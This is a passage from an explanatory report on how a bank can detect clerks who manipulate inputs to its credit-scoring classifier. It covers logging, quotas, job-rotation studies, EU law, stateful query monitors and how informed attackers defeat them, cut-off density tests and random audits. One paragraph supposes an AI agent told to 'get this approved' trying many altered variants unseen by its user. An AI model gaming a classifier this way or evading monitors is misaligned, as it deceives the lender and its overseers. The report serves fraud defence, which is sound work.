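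In Raff and colleagues' break-even formula, z rises with A, so a more accurate ordinary model leaves more room for a robust model to help, because an attack on the ordinary model turns more correct decisions into wrong ones. Their conclusion that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the ordinary model is least accurate therefore doesn't follow from the formula.

The paper also rates each combination of attack type and attacker knowledge, based on the researchers' own judgement for an average company. It rates gray-box evasion "Realistic", with a medium probability and a cost from low to high. Black-box evasion is also "Realistic" but has a low probability, and white-box evasion is "Impractical", with a probability near zero. The researchers recommend against robust models for most companies, but make an exception for banks and other financial institutions, where the possible reward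 keeps attackers trying. They advise these institutions to do a risk assessment for each model, use robust training for the most exposed ones, and change procedures that don't involve machine learning.

The exception covers the invented bank, but the paper's formula weighs against robustness for a bank with one dishonest clerk. These are consistent if the exception is mainly about outsiders, who can attack a bank's fraud detectors in large numbers and would make p much higher. To apply the formula to the clerk, the bank would first need to estimate p, which it can do with random audits.

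### Whether an insider has an easier way

Raff and colleagues argue that an attacker powerful enough to know everything about a model probably has easier ways to do harm than altering inputs. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues discussed how someone could alter a medical image so that a classifier changed its finding from cancer to benign, or the reverse. Raff and colleagues reply that anyone who could reach the image and change it undetected could more simply edit the patient's record. Similarly, they argue that malware writers don't need to study the detector because they can hide a program from antivirus software with cheap, ready-made tools.

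The argument is persuasive for a hospital employee who can write to patient records, and a case of the same kind is recorded in finance. *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), by the US Secret Service and CERT, describes two credit union employees who altered credit reports for payment over several months from the fall of 1996. Altering credit reports was part of their normal job, so they did not need to fool anything. Losses exceeded $215,000, according to CU Times' *Greed most common reason for insider crimes in financial services* (2004), which also notes that most of the incidents in the study required little technical skill. Lenders use credit reports to calculate their scores, so one false report could also have changed decisions at several lenders.

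The objection that insiders have easier options than changing a classifier's input is weaker in medical billing. Suppose a hospital employee submits claims to an insurer, whose classifier approves or refuses them. She can't edit the decision because it sits in the insurer's system. Her easiest option is to change how she describes the treatment on the claim, since a slightly more serious description may turn a refusal into a payment.

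A loan officer can be in the same position inside one company, as the European bank's officers were when they met an automatic refusal. If a bank takes away its staff's editing rights, for example by having one person enter a case and another decide it, it closes the easier route, and changing the input becomes the next best one. Raff and colleagues accept in general terms that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking the model eventually takes the least effort.

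The objection is stronger against computed perturbations. For the applicant on 3,000 euros, a flat 300 euros of extra income works as well as the calculated 96, so the calculation helps the clerk only if somebody checks the amount. Even then, it doesn't help if the bank compares every form with a payslip to the last euro, because the bank catches both figures. It does help if, for example, the staff who check the files ignore differences of up to 5 percent, because the extra 96 euros gets through and the extra 300 doesn't.

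## Limiting and logging access to the classifier

A payslip check can reveal changes only to figures that appear on a payslip. For the other entries, the bank depends on limiting what each account can do with the classifier and on logging its use. Each access limit lowers one or two factors in the loss formula, n × s × c × d, but nearly all the limits take up honest clerks' time.

### Logins, privileges and quotas

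Giving each clerk a personal login mainly shortens d, the time until discovery. Clerks at a shared counter must then sign in and out whenever they change places. Ten changes a day at thirty seconds each take only five minutes, but that is enough to tempt clerks to leave a session open for one another. A card reader that switches users in two seconds may improve the access log more than a rule against sharing sessions would.

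Least privilege can limit the damage from false entries, but it can't prevent them. If her account handles only loans up to 10,000 euros, c is capped. If it opens only the records of her own branch's customers, she has fewer applications to alter. If she can't search or export decided cases, she has to collect the 300 applications for her surrogate by hand. These restrictions also inconvenience customers who go to the wrong branch and keep clerks from covering for sick colleagues.

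A bank can easily overlook its practice systems. A training copy of the form, or a loan calculator for customers, may run the real model without keeping a log, so a clerk could test altered entries there as often as she liked. The bank should either log these systems as it does the live one or run a cruder model on them.

A daily quota caps n, but one loose enough for honest work barely affects this clerk. If she normally enters thirty applications and the limit is forty, she can still alter one a day and has ten spare queries. The quota does slow down someone using a script, because at ten spare queries a day, the 1,000 queries that published black-box attacks can need would take 100 working days.

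### Resubmissions and entries nobody can check

With a lock on resubmission, a supervisor would compare the old and new figures after a refusal before the system accepted a second version. This lowers s, the share of altered applications that the classifier approves, because the clerk can no longer keep changing the figures until one version passes. The lock has to apply to the customer rather than the application number, since the clerk in the opening example opened a new application.

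This takes a lot of supervisors' time. If half of the four or five refusals that each clerk gets in a day contain an honest mistake, and a supervisor spends five minutes on each of those, the total is about 11 minutes per clerk per day. For 200 clerks, the bank would need nearly five full-time supervisors. The lock also doesn't stop a clerk who prepares her change on a surrogate and submits it once, and it may encourage others to overstate more on the first attempt.

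A second person can check the entries that no document supports, such as a starting date that the bank takes on the applicant's word. This also lowers s. To save time, the bank could score each form twice, once as entered and once with the unsupported entries set to their worst plausible values, and have a colleague check only the forms whose answer changes.

In the three-field model, an applicant who earns 4,000 euros, spends 30 percent of it on debt and reports four years in the job has a z of 2.52. With zero years in the job, z is 1.52, still above the 1.386 needed to pass, so nobody has to call the employer. The applicant who earns 3,000 euros, and whose reported time in the job includes five invented months, passes with a z of 1.404. Without the job entry, z falls to 0.30, so a colleague calls the employer.

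The colleague should start from the customer's papers, because someone given a completed form to approve will tend to approve it. The check also fails if the colleague and the person who completed the form are friends. ACFE lists override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 percent of its fraud cases, and a lack of controls in 33 percent.

### Job rotation in Argentina and India

Moving staff between posts shortens d if the successor notices what the predecessor did. Staff who expect to be moved may also change what they enter. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, tested this with the internal records of a large multinational bank in Argentina. The bank recommended that a loan officer handle the same business borrower for no more than three years.

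Each month the officer gave every firm a risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5. Ratings of 1 to 3 were the officer's own judgement, and 4 and 5 were for firms in default or foreclosure. A computer produced a second rating from verifiable data alone, such as financial statements, repayment history and collateral. The records start in December 1997 and cover 1,248 firms and 100 officers. The main analysis stops in December 2001, because Argentina's central bank then withdrew public access to the credit registry that the researchers needed for comparison.

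Comparing officers who moved with officers who stayed would be misleading, because the bank often reassigned firms that got into trouble. The three-year rule solved this problem because the rotation date depended only on when the officer and the firm were first paired. A pairing that reached month 34 had a 58 percent chance of ending within the next three months. Hertzberg and colleagues also controlled for the ratings that other banks gave the same firm in the same month, to separate changes in the officers' candour from changes in the firms.

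At the end of the first year of a pairing, firms rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default within twelve months than firms rated 1. By the end of the second year the gap had vanished, so the officer's ratings no longer predicted default. At the end of the third year, when the officer was about to move, the gap was 28 points. Officers also rated firms more harshly as the move approached, by an average of 12 percent of a standard deviation over the last year.

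The same pattern appeared among officers whom the bank ended up leaving in place, which suggests that the threat of a successor was enough. The threat worked because officers' careers were at stake. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed 15 percent fewer firms, but the damage was two to four times larger if a successor exposed the bad news. Rotation had no effect among the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were more settled.

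This is good evidence that a personnel rule can change what staff report, but only indirect evidence about a classifier. The officers were distorting an opinion. The computer rating, which is closer to the loan clerk's classifier, showed no pattern around the three-year mark, probably because officers had no discretion over its inputs. Berg and colleagues found that staff can manipulate hard figures too, and we cannot tell from the Argentine data whether rotation would have stopped them. The effect was also temporary, and it depended on a successor reviewing the same borrower, whereas a loan clerk often sees an applicant only once.

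Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found the opposite effect at a public sector bank in India that also moved its loan officers after three years. The officers made crop loans to farmers who had no accounts and paid no taxes, so a successor could check very little. Each loan was due in a single payment after twelve months, so an officer near the end of a posting knew that any default would come to light under someone else. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected tenure were 10 percent more likely to default than earlier ones. The increase was 18 percent for loans made in the last three months and 22 percent for those made in the last month.

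Loans that should have passed to a successor but stayed with the same officer also did worse. This suggests that officers chose borrowers carelessly, because no successor had yet had a chance to neglect the loans. The Indian files made it easy to check whether a farmer had defaulted before, and officers lent less often to past defaulters as their move approached, as the Argentine study would predict.

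Rotation therefore seems to improve the entries that a successor can verify and may worsen the rest. For the loan clerk, that would mean fewer invented salaries and perhaps more invented starting dates, so rotation can supplement a second person's checks but can't replace them. Making the rotation date unpredictable might help. Bhowal and colleagues found suggestive evidence that, among loans handed from one officer to another, loans from officers who served their full term defaulted more than loans from officers moved early.

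In ACFE's fraud cases, organisations with job rotation or compulsory holidays had a median loss of $65,000 and a median fraud duration of 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months at the others. Only 27 percent of the organisations had such a policy, and it was four times as common among those with at least 100 employees as among smaller ones, so other differences may explain part of the gap. A compulsory fortnight's leave, during which a colleague takes over the clerk's customers, is cheaper than moving her, and the bank loses less of her knowledge of them.

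### A decision without a score

Returning only "approve" or "refuse" lowers s, because the clerk can no longer see how close she is to the threshold. But honest staff also lose useful information. A clerk who sees 0.79 can suggest a smaller loan or ask whether the customer forgot a source of income, and she may notice when the model gives an absurd score to an ordinary file.

Applicants also have a right to reasons. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a formula alone would not be enough. It suggested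 that the customer could be told how much different personal data would have changed the result.

For the applicant with an income of 3,000 euros, such an explanation would read "with 96 euros more income a month, we would have approved the loan", which is the input change the clerk needs. The bank can't follow the court's suggestion and also keep this number secret from everyone.

The bank can control when the score appears and who can act on it. If the system freezes the submitted figures before it gives any reason, and requires a fresh document for whichever field the reason names, the clerk learns from the reason which entry the bank will check next. The full score can go to the person who handles appeals and is not allowed to enter applications. Freezing the figures would not by itself justify showing scores to clerks, because a clerk could work out the weights of the three-field model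 from the scores of four different customers.

### What a log entry should hold

An access log needs enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the case to reconstruct a decision months later. The table shows a useful entry for two submissions by the clerk, who adds five months to the applicant's time in the job.

| Field | First submission | Second submission |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The clerk's own login | The clerk's own login |
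| Time | 10:12 | 10:19 |
| Case | Customer 4471, application A | Customer 4471, application B |
| Full input | Income 3,000; debt payments 1,500; 4 years 0 months in job | Income 3,000; debt payments 1,500; 4 years 5 months in job |
| Earlier versions | None | Application A, 10:12 |
| Model version | 7 | 7 |
| Score | 0.786 | 0.803 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |
| Override | None | None |

Without the customer number, applications A and B would look unrelated. Without the full input, a reviewer would see a refusal followed by an approval and no reason for the difference. The model version matters because banks retrain their classifiers. Under the retrained model described earlier, application B would score 0.788 and fail, so a reviewer who reran it without knowing the version might suspect that somebody had overruled the classifier, although the empty override field shows that nobody did.

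Suppose the borrower stops paying after ten months and a reviewer opens the record. It shows one changed field, seven minutes between the entries and a score that moved just past the cut-off. The reviewer rings the employer, who confirms exactly four years of employment. The clerk says the customer corrected the date at the counter, and nothing in the log disproves this. To settle the matter, the bank needs the customer's original statement, such as a signed form or a scan, with its own time stamp. If the clerk had prepared the change at home, the log would show only application B, and the customer's original statement would be the only trace of the true date.

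The log is also a risk if clerks can read it. It pairs thousands of complete forms with exact scores, which is better training data for a surrogate model than anything a clerk could copy out by hand. The bank should restrict who can read the log and record who does.

AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, make it harder to tell who did what when they work under an employee's login. The log shows the clerk's name whether she typed the form herself, told an agent to enter the customer's papers, or told it to "get this approved". In the last case, the agent might try many variants of the form within a minute, and the clerk might never learn which figure it changed. The bank could give each agent its own identity, tied to the employee who started it, and log both names with the instruction. A quota would have to cover the clerk and her agents together, or she could get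 around it by starting more agents. The bank would also have to tell staff in advance that they are responsible for what an agent submits on their behalf.

### Storage and retention

A clerk with a restricted account can't edit the log, but an administrator might. In a common form of tamper-evident storage, the system computes a hash for each entry, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any character of its source changes. Each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

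hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing the 10:12 entry also invalidates the hash of every later entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so the bank has to send the latest hash to a separate system at intervals, such as every hour. The bank can then detect changes to any entry logged before it last sent a hash. To restore altered entries, it also needs a second copy of them.

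The law often requires at least six months of logs, which is too short for this kind of fraud. The median staff fraud in ACFE's cases lasted eight months before discovery, so a bank with a six-month log would have lost the first two months of entries. Defaults can take longer still, so the bank has good reason to keep entries for the life of the loan, and to keep refused versions as well as approved ones, because the refused version holds the true figure.

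### How employers find out

A log deters people who know about it and helps investigators reconstruct what happened, but it does not stop an attack by itself. In ACFE's 2026 figures, tips uncovered 43 percent of frauds, internal audit 15 percent and management review 13 percent. No other method, including automated transaction monitoring, accounted for more than 5 percent. The pattern was similar at banks and other financial firms, where tips uncovered 40 percent.

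Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so reports from colleagues uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds. This is encouraging for loan fraud, because a coworker may notice that one clerk's friends always get approved. An investigator can then use the log to list the suspect cases.

Organisations with a hotline found frauds after a median of 12 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Employees with fraud awareness training were perhaps 1.2 times as likely as untrained employees to submit a successful tip. ACFE claims they were more than twice as likely, because 71 percent of employee whistleblowers had received the training, but that figure doesn't account for the 67 percent of organisations that trained their employees.

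Automated monitoring's small share of detections doesn't show that it works badly, because only about half of the organisations monitored their data proactively and the figures can't include frauds that monitoring prevented. Median fraud durations ranged from 6 to 24 months across the detection methods, and ACFE concludes that active methods can be up to four times faster than waiting for the police or a confession.

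Somebody has to read the log, and it shouldn't be a branch manager whose bonus depends on lending volume. ACFE's examiners named a lack of management review as the main weakness in 18 percent of cases. Suppose internal auditors draw twenty of each clerk's applications at random every month. If a clerk alters one application in thirty, the chance of drawing at least one altered file is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or 49 percent. If the auditors can disprove only half of the false entries, they have about a 29 percent chance of catching her each month, and it would take three or four months on average.

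With 200 clerks, this means auditing 4,000 files a month. If each file takes fifteen minutes, the work takes 1,000 hours, or six or seven full-time auditors, who would cost a bank with one dishonest clerk more than they saved it. The sample becomes affordable if the auditors concentrate on the entries most likely to be false.

### What laws and standards ask for

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisation using it follow its operation.

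The article doesn't specify which fields a credit classifier's log must contain. It lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A bank could probably comply with a log that omits refused first versions, but that log would not show the kind of retries that exposed the European loan officers.

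*Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers of such systems. Banks keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires. A bank can justify keeping them for more than six months by how long loans take to fail.

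None of these duties applies to credit classifiers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act also has a grace period for systems already in use, so an old credit model could remain exempt from the logging duty for longer if its design doesn't change significantly. The high-risk credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

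NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, comes closer to describing a log entry. Its basic list covers what happened, when and where, the source and outcome of the event, and the identity of anyone involved. Other controls cover separation of duties, regular review of the records and protecting them from alteration. Because the catalogue is written for any computer system, "clerk submitted application B, approved" would satisfy the basic list without the full input or the model version, although an organisation can add such fields.

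MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks also lists countermeasures, including limiting the number and rate of queries, giving less detailed outputs, controlling access to models in live use, and logging inputs and outputs. These correspond to the quota, the hidden score, least privilege and the access log. They work better against an outsider with a script than against a clerk who needs only two queries. To guard against the clerk, the bank has to add the lock and the second signature from ordinary fraud control.

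### Limits on watching employees

A log of every keystroke covers honest clerks as well as suspects. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to this data, so the bank needs a legitimate purpose, may collect only what that purpose requires, and can't keep the data indefinitely. A bank that introduced the log to detect fraud can't simply reuse it to rank clerks by speed.

The European Court of Human Rights set limits on monitoring employees in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), in which an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The court found a violation of his right to private life because the Romanian courts had not properly examined, among other things, whether he had received notice of the monitoring and its extent, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Logging loan applications is much easier to defend than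 reading private messages, since the log contains only what the clerk did with the bank's own system. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, also has a say over technical systems that can monitor staff behaviour.

Article 26 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, also requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system on them at the workplace. The credit classifier scores applicants, so the clerks may not count as affected. But the Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, and software that gives each clerk a suspicion score could easily fall into that category. EU countries may keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still includes that provision.

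The European bank recorded its officers' scoring trials without their knowledge, which would be hard to justify under these rules. An announced log probably also deters people, which a secret one can't do.

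## Monitoring the inputs

An access log helps only if somebody searches it for signs of manipulation. The bank can compare each application with the clerk's earlier ones, look for scores that cluster just above the cut-off, check entries against outside records, or re-examine files at random. The examples again use the invented bank, where one of the 200 clerks alters an application every day, costing the bank 225,000 euros in a year.

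### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A clerk searching for the point where the classifier's decision changes will submit a series of nearly identical queries, which stateful detection is designed to catch. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists what such a monitor needs besides the classifier: a way to reduce each query to a compact form, a store of earlier queries and a similarity threshold. If a new query resembles a stored one more closely than the threshold allows, the system rejects it or blocks the account.

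For the three-field loan model, the bank could measure the distance between two forms as

d = √( (ΔI/1)² + (ΔD/0.15)² + (ΔY/5)² )

where ΔI, ΔD and ΔY are the differences in income (in thousands of euros), debt ratio and years in the job. The divisors are the typical spread of each field among applicants, invented here. Two forms that differ only by five months in the job are 0.08 apart. An unrelated applicant with an income of 2,800, a debt ratio of 0.40 and seven years in the job is 0.92 away from the applicant on 3,000 euros. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore flag the near-copy and pass the stranger. Among thousands of stored forms, however, some strangers will be closer than 0.2 by coincidence, so the bank should compare forms for the same customer first. Image monitors can't do this, because a picture has no customer number.

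Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the method for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They kept a separate history for each account and used a neural network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures got similar numbers. The monitor flagged a picture if its average distance to the 50 nearest pictures in the account's history fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1 percent of an ordinary set of pictures.

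Chen and colleagues then ran two existing attacks against the monitor. One needed an average of 14,720 queries to alter a single picture, setting off the monitor 288 times. The other needed 325,200 queries and set it off 6,377 times. Both attacks succeeded every time, because the test assumed that an attacker who lost an account would open another and continue. The number of detections therefore measures how many accounts an attacker needs, which is at least 288 per picture.

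*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) instead compares queries across all accounts. It cuts each picture into short overlapping strips, computes a hash of each strip and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. If more than 25 match an earlier fingerprint, it flags the query. It detected all the attacks in the main test, most of them within two to seven queries, although one slow attack took 19 to 48. It flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of honest queries. When it also rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

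A bank could adapt this idea by hashing each of the form's twenty fields separately, with a secret value mixed in. Two forms for one customer that differ only in income would match in nineteen fields, and the monitor's operators would not need to see anyone's financial details.

Attackers who know how a monitor works have often defeated it. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by judging the whole series of queries. Their system links each query to the most similar earlier ones, so an attack forms a branching tree that honest queries rarely produce. Informed attackers succeeded 4.08 percent of the time against this system, compared with 77.63 percent against Blacklight and 87.72 percent against another older monitor. The system falsely flagged 0.04 percent of honest queries.

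The newest result is in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), which describes a system that looks for similar queries and then tests whether the classifier's scores follow a pattern over time, since an attacker chooses each query based on the last answer. The test data included stills from fixed cameras, which look alike even when there is no attack. On large photographs, the system detected 98 percent of the queries from one attack and, to the nearest percent, all of those from the other four, with an average false-positive rate of 0.06. Blacklight with its default settings detected 91 percent on average, with a false-positive rate of 0.42.

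Lee and colleagues define that rate both as the share of flagged queries that are honest and as the share of honest queries that are flagged. They can't have used the first definition, because their detection rate would then be the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack. The two rates would have to add up to one, but they don't. The 0.06 more likely follows the second definition.

At the invented bank, which handles 6,000 applications a day, a rate of 6 percent would mean 360 false alarms a day, while 0.04 percent would mean two or three. Which rate is closer to the bank's depends on how similar honest loan forms are to one another. These tests all used images, and there appears to be no published test on loan data. Loan forms probably resemble the camera stills more than a random set of photographs, because staff re-enter applications for ordinary reasons, and officers at the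 European bank submitted the average application 1.83 times.

Checking the direction of the changes would remove some of these false alarms. Lee and colleagues' statistical test needs a series of at least 15 queries, far more than a clerk would submit for one customer, but the bank can pool her resubmissions across customers. Suppose that 60 percent of resubmissions at the bank raise the score, since customers are more likely to query a refusal than an approval. If 18 of one clerk's last 20 raised it, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.4 percent, so among 200 honest clerks, roughly one would still reach that number.

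*Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, suggests a simple version of stateful detection. The system counts similar earlier queries and sends the application to a person if there are any. The article also suggests that the bank could later train the model to score such applications lower. That seems a bad idea for loans, because a customer would then be less likely to get one if a clerk had corrected a typing error.

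### Why named accounts help

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker must supply something for each account, such as a valid credit card or phone number. Li, Shan and colleagues doubted that blocking accounts would stop online attackers, who often control many, so their system rejects individual queries instead.

A clerk has one account, in her own name, and can't open another, so one correct detection is enough to end her fraud. The attackers in the 2019 test could continue after hundreds of detections. She also enters only about 7,500 applications a year, so the bank can keep all of them for comparison, while a public service with millions of queries a day may have to delete its stored queries daily. The bank loses these advantages if clerks share a login, so it should also compare applications for the same customer across clerks.

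None of this helps if an insider prepares the change on a surrogate model and submits it once, because the monitor then has nothing to compare it with. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest combining the monitor with a robust model. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated attackers who could estimate the model's slopes perfectly, which is close to what a well-informed clerk could do. Their detector, Blacklight, caught all of the attacks that took about six queries on average, but only 81 percent of those that took about three.

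### Scores that bunch above the cut-off

If a clerk keeps her changes small, she leaves a pattern across many applications even when she submits each one only once, because scores that should have been below the cut-off end up just above it. In Colombia, a similar jump in the distribution of poverty scores at the eligibility threshold exposed manipulation.

Economists developed a formal test for manipulation around a cut-off to check regression discontinuity studies. These studies compare people just above and just below a cut-off as if chance had placed them there, so they fail if people can choose their side. In *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, McCrary (2007) gives the example of a doctor who sends heart patients to two waiting rooms, planning to give everyone in one room a drug and everyone in the other a placebo. If the patients find out,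 the room where the drug will be given fills up.

McCrary's density test has two steps. The researcher draws a histogram of the scores with narrow bars, none of which crosses the cut-off. Then the researcher fits a smooth curve to the bars on each side separately and compares the heights of the two curves where they meet the cut-off:

θ = ln f⁺ − ln f⁻

Here f⁺ is the height just above the cut-off and f⁻ the height just below. If nobody manipulates the scores, θ should be close to zero. McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives, where no candidate can fix the result precisely, and found no jump at 50 percent of the vote. He found a clear jump in House votes on bills, where members can make deals and see how the others voted. According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), a newer version of the test by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma requires one smoothing choice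 instead of two and is more reliable near the cut-off.

For a single clerk, who has few applications near the cut-off, the bank can use a simpler test. It counts the applications just above and just below the cut-off and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) gives an example from local elections, with 47 cases just below the cut-off and 53 just above, where the probability is 62 percent. An example in the 2023 volume of the same title has a split of 16 to 25, and the probability is still 21 percent. A clerk with 16 refusals just below the cut-off and 25 approvals just above it has therefore given the bank little reason for suspicion.

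At the invented bank, the dishonest clerk gets about a dozen altered applications approved each month. Suppose that a dozen of her honest applications also score just above the cut-off and a dozen just below, and that the altered ones all land just above. The split is 12 below to 24 above, so θ is roughly ln 2, or 0.69. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 6.5 percent of the time, so one month gives only weak evidence. After three months the split is 36 to 72, and the probability is less than 0.1 percent. If the altered applications started out just below the cut-off, the split is even more uneven, because they are missing from that side.

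The same clerk does not show up in the bank-wide figures. The 200 clerks together have about 2,400 honest applications a month on each side, and chance alone moves the difference between the sides by about 70. So the bank has to test each employee separately. If it tests 200 clerks every month and investigates every result with a probability below 5 percent, it can expect up to 120 false alarms a year. Testing each clerk's last three months together and requiring a probability below 0.1 percent cuts the false alarms to a handful but delays detection.

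The bank-wide test is still useful for finding a habit that has spread among staff. It is also worth running separately on first and final entries. Bunching only in the final entries suggests that clerks are retrying, while bunching in the first entries suggests that they, or the customers, already know roughly where the cut-off is.

Scores can bunch just above the cut-off for legitimate reasons. If the loan amount enters the score, a clerk may help a refused applicant just over the cut-off by suggesting a smaller loan, which is good service. Auditors can check for other explanations with a placebo test, repeating the count at values where the decision doesn't change, such as 0.75 and 0.85. If the clerk's scores jump there too, the cause is probably something in the model or in her customers.

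Tree models give many applicants the same score, so the bars of the histogram are uneven even without manipulation. The count test still works, and economists have versions for scores that take only certain values. If the bank knows that its tree model's score jumps at an income of 3,100 euros, it can also count recorded incomes on either side of 3,100.

Some banks use more than one rule, such as a minimum score and a minimum income, and a clerk may need to alter either figure or both. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2026) extends the test to this case. The extended test selects the applications closest to the boundary that the rules form together and checks whether about half fall on each side along each stretch of it, so it can detect manipulation of just one figure.

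The density test misses changes that go both ways. In McCrary's example, teachers raise some exam scores and lower as many others, which leaves no jump. A loan clerk seems unlikely to do this, and two other gaps matter more. If she alters one application a month, the pattern stays hidden for years, and if she overstates income generously, the altered scores spread out instead of bunching. The next check finds generous overstatement most easily.

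### Checking entries against other records

The bank can check each entry the clerk typed against a payslip, a tax record, a credit bureau file or the employer's answer by phone, and flag any that differs by more than a set tolerance. This works on a single application and doesn't depend on how the clerk arrived at the false figure. Colombia's redesigned poverty score relied on the same approach.

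If the tolerance is 5 percent, the 96 extra euros get through. A tolerance of 1 percent would catch them, but would also flag many legitimate differences, such as a bonus that one document includes and another leaves out.

The bank can keep its tolerance and count how often each clerk's small differences favour the customer. Honest slips should help and hurt customers about equally often. Suppose that 40 of a clerk's files contain a small difference within the tolerance, and that 31 of the 40 favour the customer. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, 31 or more would favour the customer in only about one in 2,900 such sets of 40. If small differences tend to favour customers across the bank, for example because people round their income up, the auditors should replace the expected share of one half with the bank's average.

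Reconciliation cannot check entries that appear in no record, such as a starting date at a small employer that nobody phones to confirm. It also cannot check judgements, such as whether a part-time contract counts as "employed", and it does not detect forged papers. To monitor judgements, the bank can compare how often each clerk chooses the more favourable category for similar customers, although a clerk in a town with many part-time workers will look unusual without having done anything wrong.

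To check who benefits, O'Reilly's article also recommends running the model on the organisation's own employees, consultants and contractors and looking for unusually favourable predictions. In the clerk's case, the bank would also need to include people connected to her, such as applicants who share her address or phone number, or who have sent money to her account. If the bank normally approves 85 percent of applicants, 14 approvals out of 14 among her connections would happen by chance about 10 percent of the time. A reviewer should still read those files, because there are only 14 of them.

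This is probably the best way to find a clerk who helps one friend a year, whom the statistical tests can't detect. It misses customers who pay her in cash and have no other link to her. It also uses personal data about people who may have no connection to the bank's staff, so it needs the same legal basis and notice as the access log.

The article also proposes scoring each application with a second, simple, trusted model and sending it to a person if the two models disagree strongly. That could catch a perturbation that exploits a quirk of one complicated model. It would not catch an inflated salary, because a higher income improves the score from both models. The article presents its ideas as a brainstorm and doesn't test them, so they are better evidence of what is feasible than of what works.

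### Random audits

A random audit doesn't depend on any pattern in the inputs. A computer picks files after the decision, and an auditor checks every entry against the original documents and outside sources. Clerks must not be able to predict or influence which files are picked.

Suppose the bank audits 2 percent of all files and the auditor always recognises an altered one. Each altered file then has a 98 percent chance of escaping, so the probability of catching at least one of k altered files is

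1 − 0.98ᵏ

The chance of catching the clerk is about 51 percent after 35 altered files and 95 percent after 150. On average, it takes 1/0.02, or 50, altered files to catch her. At one a day, that is 50 working days instead of 250, and the expected loss falls from 225,000 to 45,000 euros. In about one case in twenty, however, she gets past 150 files and costs the bank more than 135,000 euros.

Auditors don't recognise every altered file. If they can disprove only half of the false entries, the chance of detection per file falls from 2 to 1 percent. The expected wait doubles to 100 files and the expected loss to 90,000 euros. The probability of detection within 150 files falls from 95 to 78 percent. Giving auditors sources good enough to disprove the other half would therefore help as much as doubling the number of audits.

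Auditing 2 percent of 1.5 million applications a year means 30,000 files. At fifteen minutes each, this takes 7,500 hours, or about four full-time auditors. The bank can get more from fewer audits by auditing some files at a higher rate than others. Suppose it audits one in five of the approvals just above the cut-off, which make up about 2 percent of all applications, and one in a hundred of the rest, for a total of about 20,700 files. If the clerk's successful alterations all land just above the cut-off and the auditors recognise them, they catch her after about eight altered files on average, by which point she has cost the bank about 7,300 euros.

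The bank has to keep the low audit rate elsewhere, because otherwise a clerk who learned the rule could avoid the audits altogether by overstating more. The bank can also use files chosen at random to estimate how common manipulation is, which it otherwise doesn't know when deciding whether to use a robust model. If auditors checked 30,000 random files thoroughly and found no alterations, the bank could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one file in 10,000 was altered. A single clerk who alters one file a day would alter one in 6,000, so a year of clean audits would make even one such clerk unlikely.

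### A careless clerk and a careful one

Suppose two dishonest clerks each alter one application a day. The careless one raises the customer's income but leaves the real payslip in the file, and she resubmits after each refusal until the application passes. The careful one uses a surrogate model to work out what to change, then submits once. She alters only how long the customer has been in their job, which the bank takes on the customer's word.

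| Check | Careless clerk | Careful clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Stateful detection | Flags the second entry for the same customer | No signal |
| Clustering at the cut-off | Clear after about three months | Clear after about three months if she keeps the changes small |
| Reconciliation with records | The payslip shows the false income, unless it is within the tolerance | No signal unless somebody rings the employer |
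| Random audit of 2 percent | Caught after 50 altered files on average | Caught after 100 on average, if auditors can disprove half of her entries |

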